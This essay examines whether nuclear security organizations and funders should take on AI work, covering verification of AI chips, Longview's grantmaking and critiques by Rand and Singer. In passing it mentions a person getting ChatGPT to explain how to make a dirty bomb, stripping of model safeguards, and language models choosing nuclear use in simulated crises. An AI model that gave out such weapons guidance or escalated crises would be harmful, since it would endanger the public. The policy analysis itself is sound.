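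However, the argument supports work on AI only where AI changes a nuclear decision or capability. Being inside the command system isn't enough. Lin notes that staff there almost certainly write reports with software that suggests the next word, and nobody objects. But AI outside the command system can also add to nuclear risk. If a commander let AI attack satellites in a conventional war, and those satellites also served the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might fear that its deterrent was the real target.

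By this test, the argument covers only part of the work nuclear organizations have taken on since 2023. In the Federation of American Scientists' project for the Future of Life Institute, it covers the work on deterrence. The rest may well be worth doing, but any part that doesn't bear on nuclear weapons needs a different justification.

The best answer to an AI problem may also be one that predates AI. False warnings are especially dangerous when a country has silo-based missiles that it must launch quickly or lose. Lin observes that getting rid of those missiles would reduce the danger, with or without AI, though he takes no position on whether to do it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a launch, and that the real dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. Nuclear specialists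 were studying arms races and miscalculation long before AI, so an organization that replaced them with AI experts would lose the people best able to judge what AI had changed.

### Andrew Jones's case for taking nuclear skills to AI

Jones (2025) asks nuclear specialists to go much further in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, an essay the European Leadership Network published in April 2025. He says more capable AI is likely to speed up military decisions, strengthen cyberattacks and lead to an arms race between states. He says nuclear specialists understand such situations and are well placed to help govern them. Like nuclear technology, AI is also both useful and dangerous. Nuclear science produced reactors and bombs, and AI could improve medical diagnosis or help someone make a biological weapon.

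Jones notes that nuclear specialists already work on military AI, and he wants them to take part in AI policy more broadly. Some AI experts have begun to borrow from nuclear theory. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to dominate AI in order to deter them. Jones finds the nuclear analogy provocative, but thinks it shows the need for international governance.

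He then concedes the main objections. Nuclear weapons are unique in their destructive power. AI is largely outside state control, is harder to contain, and has no reliable tools for verification. Jones replies that this is "not a reason for disengagement" but a reason to lead, and he suggests several ways to do so:

- **Company safety policies.** Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each written voluntary rules meant to prevent catastrophic harm from their models, including nuclear harm. Nuclear specialists could teach the companies about nuclear risks, help refine the rules, and work toward a common standard.
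- **Meetings.** Nuclear groups could invite AI company staff to their workshops, including those that aren't about AI, and to Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues.
- **Export control.** The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which countries coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, offers a parallel for controls on AI technology.
- **Norms.** People who have worked on disarmament could share what they know about building norms between rivals, at the United Nations and at summits on military AI.

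Jones's reply to the objections is the weakest step in his argument. The difficulty of the problem is a reason for somebody to work on it, but not for nuclear specialists in particular. If nuclear methods can't verify limits on AI, specialists in those methods may have no special advantage. Jones adds that AI experts reportedly trust non-governmental organizations more than companies, but that would help any non-governmental group. He also credits nuclear governance with preventing any further use of nuclear weapons, which nobody can establish because deterrence and luck are also possible explanations.

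His proposal on company policies is easier to assess, because something close to it has happened. In August 2025 Anthropic said it was working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and with the national laboratories. As Salem reported in *NNSA teams up with AI company* (2025), they were building a tool to detect when an AI model gives out dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. AI companies evidently want nuclear expertise. But Anthropic got it from a government agency, and most policy analysts have little to add on how a weapon works. They could be more useful on other parts of a safety policy, such as who outside the company checks it and how competitors might come to accept the same rule.

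### How far nuclear methods transfer

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), published in the Bulletin, argues that the differences between the two technologies matter more than the similarities. Civilian power reactors can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can watch for enrichment beyond what a reactor needs. Peaceful and harmful uses of AI are harder to separate, because the same model might help one person design a drug and another make a nerve agent. The AI industry is also mostly private. In 2023, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing a shipment of centrifuges, but anyone can copy a model that its developer has released and cheaply remove its safeguards.

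These differences make verification especially hard. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so experts developed equipment that could tell the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument does the same for software. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, say that methods for examining the inside of an AI model are still too immature to give results that all experts would accept. Lin is more pessimistic and concludes that no agreement to limit military AI could be verifiable, because an inspector can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running, and a determined cheat could disguise the code.

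Other researchers propose inspecting the hardware instead. Training the most advanced models requires large numbers of specialized chips, which few companies can make. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw nuclear lessons for AI, several of which treat chips much as nuclear inspectors treat uranium. In one of these studies, Mauricio Baker argues that focusing on chips could reduce the problem to a size that nuclear inspectors have handled before.

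Some proposals copy nuclear practice closely. START, the US–Soviet arms treaty of 1991, let inspectors watch what left certain missile plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using the same method to stop anyone from secretly moving chips in or out of a data centre, and estimates that the method could be ready in under two years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites them as a precedent for continuous monitoring of chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could visit data centres now, but visits take too much labour to provide continuous coverage, and the most demanding audits, designed to catch active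 deception, are not yet feasible.

Nuclear history also suggests that AI inspections would take a long time to arrange. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before governments settled its model inspection agreement. The US–Soviet arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods, after Soviet objections to inspectors had held up earlier efforts. Satellites would be less useful for verifying an AI agreement because, although they can count missile silos, they can't detect what a data centre is computing.

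Lin and the researchers who favour chip controls are partly addressing different problems. He is concerned with what AI does in weapons and command systems, where a modest computer might be enough. They mostly want to limit the training of very powerful models. Counting chips could show whether a country was able to train such a model, but not whether its early-warning centre used one. Nuclear verification therefore transfers best to limits on training, which have little to do with nuclear weapons, and worst to AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Even in data centres, Hatz notes two limits to the comparison with uranium: chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and hardware controls may fail once a trained model has leaked.

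The nuclear model of export control applies only partly to AI. The supply of advanced chips is concentrated enough that a suppliers' group could control it. But Klyman and Piliero say that Nvidia, the chip designer, has repeatedly got around US export controls, and that many models only a generation behind the best are free to download. China could also see a chip suppliers' group as a way to preserve the US lead. Hatz cites research that found the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to do that.

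Talks and norms transfer most easily to AI because they don't require anyone to count or inspect it. Klyman and Piliero reject most of the analogy but accept this part, and they recommend the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model because it restrained what ships did, regardless of the technology they carried. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who had both taken part in an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue, published proposals of this kind. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson proposed that only humans be able to start a cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command system. Jiang proposed a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

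Later that month the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Nobody has shown that the unofficial dialogue led to the agreement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the agreement as a confidence-building measure because it has no means of verification or enforcement. Cold War experience with such measures is useful here even though nobody can inspect the software.

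Hatz, who works at a Swedish centre for nuclear disarmament, has a better answer to the critics than Jones does. She found that researchers often use nuclear history for concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas, none of which requires AI to be much like a bomb. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear method won't work for AI. But AI researchers can read nuclear history for themselves, so her finding supports studying it more than hiring nuclear specialists. The case for hiring them has to rest on skills that are hard to learn from books, such as keeping a dialogue with Chinese experts going when relations are bad, or negotiating what an inspector may see.

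Nuclear specialists do not have to lead the work either. Fujimoto and Benz argue that existing arms control is unprepared for military AI. They want AI researchers to take a leading role after learning how arms-control experts think about agreements and deterrence. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws lessons for AI policy from nuclear verification, such as defining terms carefully and preparing the technical work before politicians want it. The newsletter also proposes an expert exchange on verification, which a nuclear organization could join without creating an AI department.

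### Different staff and different projects

A course in AI for existing nuclear staff suits a project on whether AI threatens mobile missiles. A project to write rules for inspecting data centres is more likely to need new people or a partner from the AI field, because it requires someone with experience of inspections and someone who knows chips, and neither has to know anything about missiles.

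Only the argument from nuclear expertise draws people away from nuclear questions. Studying whether AI can find hidden launchers is still research on nuclear forces, but a verification specialist who spends a year on data centres has left that field for the year, however useful the result. The amount of staff time diverted depends on how much the organization takes on. Jones's least demanding suggestion, inviting AI company staff to workshops that a nuclear group already holds, takes hardly any time, while a programme on company safety policies could occupy several people for years.

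An inspection expert who is busy with data centres can't also prepare for the next nuclear treaty. That preparation still matters, even though the end of New START has left verification specialists with no US–Russian treaty limits to check. Panda's advice to prepare the technical work early applies just as well to the next nuclear treaty.

Talks between nuclear-armed rivals about AI in command systems draw on both arguments, since the subject is nuclear and the method comes from arms control. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announced a University of Pennsylvania project to look for agreements of this kind. The project starts from the idea that governments might cooperate more easily on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on other parts of either subject. Traditional nuclear diplomacy is doing badly, and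 the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty again ended without consensus. It is not yet known whether AI offers a way around the deadlock, but nuclear organizations could help to find out with the diplomats and arms-control specialists they already employ.

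## The case for treating nuclear war and AI as one portfolio of risks

Some funders support nuclear work as one of several ways to reduce global catastrophic risks. Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute all give to more than one such cause, so nuclear projects compete with work on AI, and often on pandemics, for their money. Several of these funders have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and rough calculation to decide where a donation will do the most good. On this view, a donor who wants to prevent as much harm as possible should compare the dangers directly rather than reserve a fixed share of funding for nuclear weapons.

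### Scale, neglect and tractability

Such comparisons usually weigh how much harm a danger could do (scale), how little money and attention it already gets (neglect), and how far extra money would reduce it (tractability). An early example is GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy*, a review by the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving later grew. It covers the danger of nuclear war, the kinds of work a donor could pay for, and the foundations already in the field, which were then spending about $30 million a year.

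Christian Ruhl's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a 2023 Founders Pledge guide for philanthropists, covers the same considerations at much greater length. Ruhl argues that the largest wars matter far more than the smallest. If an act of nuclear terrorism killed 100,000 people and an all-out war killed a billion, preventing the war would be worth 10,000 times as much. Grants to prevent the two would differ in value by that ratio only if they were equally likely to succeed, which nobody can check. The likelihood of war is also very uncertain. Ruhl's average of several forecasts is about 1 percent a year for a nuclear war of any size, but he also cites an estimate by Martin Hellman of 0.1 to 10 percent.

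Donors who care most about human extinction, and who believe that AI or an engineered disease could cause it, tend to rank nuclear war lower. Ruhl reports that even the scientists with the most severe forecasts of nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities could cause, don't expect it to kill everyone directly. He still considers the question open, citing Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who argues that civilization might collapse and never recover, or recover under totalitarian rule. A donor's ranking thus depends partly on what would follow the collapse of a global industrial society, which has never happened.

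Tractability is the hardest of the three to judge. Ruhl's main example is the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program. He assumes that $10 million in philanthropy deserves 10 percent of the credit for $5 billion in government spending, or $50 of public money for each dollar donated. Benedict's figures for the same programme would raise that to about $400. The 10 percent is a guess in either case, and such a famous success is unlikely to be typical.

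Because nobody can say which nuclear projects work best, Ruhl advises donors to look for important work that other funders neglect. He also recommends "robust diversification", which means backing projects that would succeed under different conditions and favouring those that would still help in the worst ones. A donor might pay for talks to prevent a war and also for hotlines that could help to end one, since the hotlines would matter more if the talks failed.

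The Future of Life Institute is interested in nuclear weapons partly because of its interest in AI. Its grant to the Federation of American Scientists covered nuclear deterrence as one of several subjects that AI affects. But the institute has also compiled a timeline of nuclear close calls, so AI isn't the only reason for its interest.

### Ruhl's case for more nuclear money

In 2023 Ruhl estimated nuclear philanthropy at $30 to $40 million a year and said a single wealthy donor could double it. Yet he said he wouldn't argue that nuclear security should get more money than biosecurity or transformative technologies, the category that includes advanced AI. These statements are consistent because the next donation can do more good in a cause that deserves less money in total. If AI safety deserved ten times as much money as nuclear security but already received twenty times as much, the next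 million dollars should go to nuclear security.

The field is still about as small as it was then. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts its total funding at about $45 million a year worldwide, less than half of which goes to the work Longview considers most relevant to catastrophe.

A shared portfolio can also cost nuclear work money. After FTX collapsed, Longview had only about $500,000 for nuclear grants in 2023, instead of the roughly $10 million it had planned. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, could have made up the difference, but it raised its standard for funding and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity, as *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* recounts. It did give Longview $500,000 over two years for nuclear grantmaking.

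Some organizations that work on catastrophic risks also shifted effort toward AI. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* summarizes more than 25 conversations from early 2024, mostly with senior managers and researchers. It attributes part of the growth in AI safety to groups reallocating effort, such as Rethink Priorities, a research organization that started an AI policy think tank. That example doesn't show that any nuclear specialists moved to AI.

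### Shared funders or a shared purpose

Calling nuclear security part of AI risk reduction could mean two things. The weaker claim is that the same funders support both. This is true of Longview Philanthropy, which lists ten people who work on AI grants and four who work on nuclear ones. It also helped create the Emerging Challenges Fund, whose 2024 grants included $733,000 for European groups working on the EU's AI law and $210,000 for the Council on Strategic Risks to promote non-nuclear deterrence. But a foundation can fund unrelated causes, so shared funding doesn't make nuclear security part of AI risk reduction.

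The strong claim is that nuclear work is valuable mainly because it affects how AI turns out. Toma comes closest to making an argument for it. She credits Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, with the point that a nuclear war could amplify existential risks (those that could permanently ruin humanity's future) from other technologies. After such a war, she writes, leaders desperate for safety might rely more heavily on AI, and that reliance would make AI more dangerous if the systems did not do what people intended.

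Longview's 2022 announcement, *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, likewise mentioned that nuclear weapons could make other existential risks worse. But Toma, Longview and Ruhl do not defend the strong claim as it stands. Toma and Longview both offered the effect on other risks as an extra reason to prevent a nuclear war, alongside the deaths it would cause. Ruhl is more concerned that AI could make nuclear war more likely, though he thinks it could also reduce the danger if militaries manage it well. His top recommendation to donors is research on deterrence among the United States, Russia and China.

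Nuclear security could still become a subfield of AI risk reduction in practice, without anyone announcing it. There are four signs to look for:

- Donors whose main concern is AI pay for most nuclear work.
- Those donors choose the questions that nuclear researchers study.
- Funders judge nuclear projects by their effect on AI.
- New nuclear specialists get their training mainly in AI programmes.

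The evidence on money and training is mixed. Carnegie Corporation funded nuclear research in the early 1990s, long before the current interest in AI, while Open Philanthropy classified its grant for Robichaud's work under global catastrophic risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's course on AI and nuclear policy is for people in mid-career, so it adds to their earlier training.

### What Longview's nuclear fund looks for

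Longview's descriptions of its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund show how its questions have changed. In April 2024, the fund's entry on the donation site Giving What We Can, *What problem is the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund working on?*, gave four reasons for concern: the war in Ukraine, a three-way arms race, new technologies, and the shortage of philanthropy. It included AI under new technologies, as something that could further complicate leaders' decisions. The entry did not mention AI in the four kinds of work it said the fund might support: understanding the new risks, finding ways to reduce them, informing policymakers, and keeping talented people in the field.

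By October 2026 AI had become much more prominent in the priorities of Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. The first priority listed was the effects of new military technologies on deterrence, "with particular focus on the AI-nuclear intersection", though it also covered space and missile defence. Arms control had become more prominent too. In 2024 the fund had described the loss of treaties as a danger but had not listed arms control among the work it would support. By 2026 it had a separate priority for research on what arms control could look like after New START and how to persuade reluctant governments to negotiate.

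The change in wording probably exaggerates the change in what Longview funded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024) shows that Longview was already backing work on AI in NC3 in November 2024. Yet in March 2026, Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* still listed four aims for the fund that didn't mention AI: opposing destabilizing weapons, preventing an arms race, limiting unintended escalation, and building a shared understanding of the risks. A project on AI in command systems fits under limiting unintended escalation, so Longview could fund it without announcing a new priority.

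The fund's two managers come from different fields. Robichaud, who directs it, led nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie Corporation for more than a decade. Matthew Gentzel, the programme officer, came from AI policy. He had been a policy researcher with OpenAI and a director of research and analysis at the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and had worked on AI's effects on nuclear strategy. His role gives people concerned about AI a say in which questions the fund pursues. In its 2022 announcement, Longview said it was looking for a colleague whose skills would complement Robichaud's, preferably someone from effective altruism who understood longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority.

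Longview says it measures success by whether it reduces the most extreme risks, which it defines as nuclear war involving the United States, Russia and China. The funders' consortium it belongs to used a similar standard in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025). Applicants had to explain what "material impact on nuclear risk" they expected and how they would achieve it, but they did not have to show any benefit for AI safety. This counts against the strong claim, at least for Longview, because a funder that cared about nuclear war mainly for the sake of AI safety would have asked applicants to show such a benefit.

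The standard is hard to apply, however. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Carl Robichaud* (2023), Robichaud stressed how hard it is to evaluate nuclear grants, which affect policy and security only indirectly. Longview relies on research, unofficial dialogues and training because it thinks they have a good record of reaching the few people who make nuclear policy. If a paper on AI in early warning and a paper on a successor to New START reached the same officials, Longview would have to judge which had reduced the risk of war more, and its managers' prior interests could easily affect the answer.

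### Dependence on like-minded funders

Ruhl himself warned in 2023 about relying on so few funders. He said that the large ones had fairly similar worldviews, which left some very important issues "doubly neglected", meaning that they got little of the small amount of money in the field. The main example in his guide for Founders Pledge is work on limiting a nuclear war once it has begun. He searched a database of nuclear grants and found that at most one-thirtieth of the money went to such work, even counting doubtful cases. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told him that people on the left avoid the subject because it could justify new weapons, and people on the right avoid it because they would look like Dr. Strangelove.

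Catastrophic-risk funders can fill that gap, but they also share an outlook. Ruhl and Longview both put wars between great powers first, so a group that works on South Asia, or on compensation for people exposed to radiation, would rank low even if AI did not exist. That ranking is also debatable on its own terms. Ruhl cites a study estimating that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons would kill 27 million people directly and could starve more than 250 million, though he considers forecasts of nuclear winter very uncertain.

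Longview Philanthropy replies that the field has the opposite problem. According to Giving What We Can, Longview sees a fragmented set of nonprofits pursuing many non-proliferation and disarmament goals when they should be setting strict priorities for their limited money. Longview also says it often funds projects jointly with others to prevent duplication and to commission work on neglected problems. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to spread the money evenly, but a weaker one to Ruhl's worry, since funders who agree on their priorities are also likely to agree on what to leave out.

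The consortium's open call gave some protection against this. AI was one example under one of its five subject headings, and crisis management, including ways to limit or end a nuclear war, had its own heading. Carnegie Corporation of New York said applicants didn't need experience in nuclear policy and outside experts would review the proposals that reached the second round. A member could also pay for a project that the group had not chosen. But the funders wrote the headings and made the first cut themselves, so an unfamiliar idea had to appeal to at least one of them before an outside expert saw it.

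Toma had urged funders to consider whether an organization might disrupt the thinking that drives the nuclear threat, not only whether they agree with its approach. Ruhl also allows for disagreement, suggesting that donors who care about the field but reject his conclusions could give to general nuclear organizations such as Ploughshares or the Nuclear Threat Initiative. That would sustain other kinds of nuclear work only if there are enough such donors, and the field has been losing donors since the 1980s.

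## The case that the turn to AI neglects other nuclear dangers

Critics of the turn to AI want different changes. Lindsay Rand, a nuclear policy researcher at Stanford, wants diplomats to keep general discussions of AI out of certain official meetings. Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, wants researchers to study different AI risks. Other critics say that nuclear confrontation is becoming more likely while everyone is focused on AI. Of these criticisms, only the last, if it is right, is a reason to do less work on AI.

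### AI in Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have given up nuclear weapons, and five nuclear powers have promised to pursue disarmament. The members hold a review conference every five years, after three preparatory meetings. These meetings are known for their quarrels, but at the one in Geneva in July 2024, the call for more discussion of AI seemed unanimous. Supporters hoped that a shared interest in avoiding AI risks would get hostile governments talking again.

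In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Rand (2024) warned that bringing AI into these dialogues might be unproductive or even undermine what consensus exists. AI could both divert attention from other nuclear problems and become entangled with them. Russia has repeatedly refused arms control talks with the United States, saying it can't separate them from the war in Ukraine. Rand expects something similar could happen with AI. A government might refuse to discuss AI in its command system until its rival gave up the missiles that make fast decisions necessary. If the rival refused, the two governments would not discuss AI, and talks on missiles would face another obstacle.

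She also thinks vague discussion of AI does harm. If diplomats describe AI as revolutionary without saying which uses they mean, governments may become more fearful and race harder. Governments that want to lead the world in AI may see a general discussion as an attempt to hold them back.

Rand recommends a separate forum for AI, modelled on the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons under a convention on conventional arms. The forum would start with narrow technical subjects, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for verification, and leave AI in nuclear command for later. Its members would first try to agree on vocabulary and how to test what a system can do. AI specialists would take part, and policymakers would learn the basics before discussing AI in official meetings closed to outsiders. The results could go to the treaty meetings and to the regular talks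 among the five nuclear powers.

Nuclear organizations can accept all of this and still work on AI, because Rand's argument is about official diplomacy. She wants the discussion to begin in settings like the expert workshops and unofficial dialogues that these organizations already run.

Rand acknowledges, however, that the experts on autonomous weapons, her model for a dedicated forum, have failed to agree even on what an autonomous weapon is, so such a forum can also get stuck. Lin (2025) argues that nobody can assess AI in a country's nuclear command apart from the country's forces, doctrine and strategic priorities. A country that must launch its silo-based missiles within minutes has a different problem with AI from one that keeps its missiles in submarines. If Lin is right, a government that links AI to missile cuts may be describing its situation accurately, and discussing AI in a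 different forum won't separate the two subjects. Rand and Lin do agree that governments can reduce some of the risks on their own.

The best reply to Rand is that diplomats need something they can agree on. Joshua Keating, a journalist at Vox, made this point in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. He called human control over nuclear launches possible "low-hanging fruit" that could help other talks resume. He also passed on a worry from Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, that American and Russian negotiators who knew each other from decades of meetings are retiring, and the two countries are losing the habit of nuclear diplomacy. Talks on an easy subject would at least preserve some of that habit.

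Events since 2024 support both sides. Three months after Rand's commentary, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which falls within the area she considered too contentious a starting point. But they agreed only on a principle, and they did so in a bilateral meeting rather than among the treaty's many members.

The failure of the 2026 review conference is poor evidence that AI damages consensus, because the conference had already failed twice in a row by 2022. In *One Year In*, Sanders-Zakre and Shelden (2026) blame the 2022 failure largely on Russia's refusal to compromise over Ukraine.

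### Singer and the money for AI research

Singer wrote the June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers that dismissed the idea of AI launching nuclear weapons. He is a strategist at the think tank New America and a professor of practice at Arizona State University, according to AI Frontiers' *Peter W Singer*. He criticizes research funding as well as films and headlines. He starts with a King's College London study in which language models in simulated crises used nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. He writes that scores of similar projects have received millions of dollars in grants.

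Singer thinks these projects address a situation that governments will never create. An enemy could fool a model by tampering with its data, and there is no record of a real nuclear war to train it on. He also doubts that any political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life. He cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for proposals on AI from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, although a military might not advertise its most secret projects.

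The same commentary says that AI is making nuclear war more likely, because of what it does to the people in charge. Singer describes how this could happen:

- Governments may race harder over AI than they did over earlier weapons. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. Leaders who think that the winner in AI takes everything would not tolerate such a gap.
- Leaders may misjudge each other. Intelligence agencies can count missiles, but they have no comparable way to count what a rival's AI can do. In the 1950s, when the weapons were at least countable, many Americans still believed in Soviet leads in bombers and missiles that did not exist.
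- Leaders may have less time. Boost-glide missiles, which Singer says use AI to steer around sensors and defences, could cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than 10.

So Singer wants different work on AI. He wants researchers and governments to reduce the incentives for arms races, partly through better defences, and to teach political and military leaders what AI can and can't do. He also wants arms control to concentrate on hypersonic missiles. That would mean more traditional nuclear work, because it needs people who know how to define a missile in a treaty and check that countries stay within the limits.

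His account of the money is much weaker than his account of the risks. He gives no amounts for individual grants. His list of funders includes the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations, but also the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the AI company Anthropic. The Department of Defense would not have spent its share on a disarmament campaign. He also doesn't show that the nuclear foundations on the list paid for studies of machines launching weapons. Carnegie Corporation's technology grants in 2025 funded work on questions such as how new technologies alter deterrence, which is close to what he wants. MacArthur's closing programme included very little work on AI.

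Nuclear specialists also recognized the indirect danger years before Singer's commentary. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018), published eight years earlier, Edward Geist of the research organization RAND warned that AI might make people think they would lose if they hesitated, which could give them "itchier trigger fingers" while they remained nominally in control. Singer may be right about what attracts public attention, but part of the field has been working for years on the gap he describes. The New Republic makes a narrower version of Singer's complaint, arguing that reassurances about humans in the loop have drawn attention away from "left of launch" operations, in which escalation can begin before anyone has entered a launch code.

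Singer also separates the launch decision too sharply from everything that leads up to it. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the decision as the end of a long process that runs through many interdependent systems. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that some Air Force and Space Force officials want AI in that process. They think it could speed up decisions and help orders get through, though they insist that a machine will never decide to use a nuclear weapon. A study of how models behave in a nuclear crisis could therefore be useful even if no model ever controls a missile, because an officer might ask one for a list of options. Singer argues that leaders won't follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. That is plausible when a president has had a week to form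 a judgment, but less so with three minutes and a single source of information.

### The two Vox articles

Keating (2025), in *When it comes to nukes and AI, people are worried about the wrong thing*, made much the same case to a general audience in November. He argued that people should worry about a human consulting an AI before launching nuclear weapons, and that a rogue AI seizing them was far-fetched. He reported that the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, had called AI "central" to modernizing nuclear command while promising to keep a human in the loop.

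The two articles are not independent, because Keating quotes Singer saying that the good news is AI won't kill you with a nuclear weapon soon, and the bad news is humans might. Singer opened his own commentary with almost the same lines seven months later. Keating's article also came out of a fellowship with Outrider, whose foundation co-hosted the Nobel laureates' meeting in Chicago. So at least one organization in the nuclear field has already supported work that corrects the view Singer objects to.

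By July 2026 Keating had become less worried about the technology and more worried about its users. He told the Lawfare podcast that "it's the nuclear weapons you should be worried about more than the AI". One of his examples was the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran. Reporters had asked whether AI chose the target, but Keating thought it mattered more that someone had apparently supplied outdated information, in a Pentagon that wanted looser targeting rules.

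He also described a war game run by the Hoover Institution at Stanford, in which he helped to play a Chinese general advising Xi during a crisis over Taiwan. His group switched on an AI targeting system because the situation was too complicated to follow without it, but kept a human in charge of firing. He said essentially everyone who played kept a human in charge. That fits Singer's view that people will not give up the final decision, but it also supports his critics, since the players relied on the machine to identify targets.

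There is some evidence for Singer's proposal to educate leaders. Keating mentioned research in which West Point cadets who had taken a course on AI were less likely than the general public to trust a machine too readily. Cadets differ from the public in many other ways, so the course may not explain all of the difference.

Kaushik and Korda also criticized AI hype in a 2023 Vox essay, *Panic about overhyped AI risk could lead to the wrong kind of regulation*, though they did not argue that nuclear work was being neglected. They feared that sensational stories about AI, and the habit of comparing it with nuclear weapons, would produce bad rules for AI. One such story was a widely shared report of an Air Force simulation in which a drone turned on its operator. The simulation had never taken place; an officer had been describing a thought exercise. Klyman and Piliero also objected to the nuclear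 comparison a year later.

Kaushik and Korda did not dismiss the dangers. One of them had got ChatGPT to explain how to make a dirty bomb. Korda, a warhead analyst, later contributed to the Federation of American Scientists' report on AI and nuclear weapons, so he evidently saw no contradiction between criticizing hype about AI and helping with research on it.

The comparison they disliked has become more common. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* calls it ubiquitous in government rhetoric and finds it helpful on one point, the danger of giving enormous responsibility to single individuals. Its nuclear example is the rule that a US president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. That rule was dangerous long before anyone proposed putting AI in the command system, and it would remain dangerous even if the military banned AI.

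### Nuclear dangers that do not depend on AI

*The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026), a column on the local blog Rim Country Gazette, states the complaint about neglect most directly. Politicians such as Congressman Ro Khanna have proposed AI treaties with inspections, modeled on nuclear arms control. The column objects that this treats the nuclear threat as over. It argues that nuclear confrontation is becoming plausible again while everyone is "suddenly fixated" on rogue AI agents. Its main concern is tactical weapons, the smaller nuclear weapons that Russia has threatened to use in Ukraine and that existing treaties do not regulate.

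The column is about politicians and the public, and it offers no evidence on what nuclear organizations do with their time. Its point about the danger is still a fair one. Several serious problems would exist if nobody had ever built a language model:

- **Unlimited arsenals.** New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and up to 18 inspections a year, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) explains. It expired in February 2026. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.
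- **Proliferation after the strikes on Iran.** The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and again on 28 February 2026, as Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* records. In September Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, described the war as unfinished and apparently escalating again. A government under attack may decide that only a bomb of its own will prevent the next one.
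- **Nuclear testing.** The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992. In October 2025 Trump announced that testing would resume. His energy secretary then said that he had not meant nuclear explosions, but Sanders-Zakre and Shelden still considered his intentions unclear in February 2026.
- **Unsecured material.** The 2025 strikes made it nearly impossible for inspectors to account fully for Iran's nuclear material, Sanders-Zakre and Shelden write. This doesn't mean that anyone has stolen it, but inspectors can't rule that out.

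Sanders-Zakre and Shelden work for the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and are harsh critics of Trump's policies, but the announcement on testing and the end of the treaty are not in dispute.

Diplomacy has done little about the missing treaty. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Their statement does not limit any weapons. Trump wants a new agreement to include China, which has resisted because its arsenal is much smaller. Somebody has to work out how one treaty could cover three unequal arsenals, and knowledge of machine learning won't help much.

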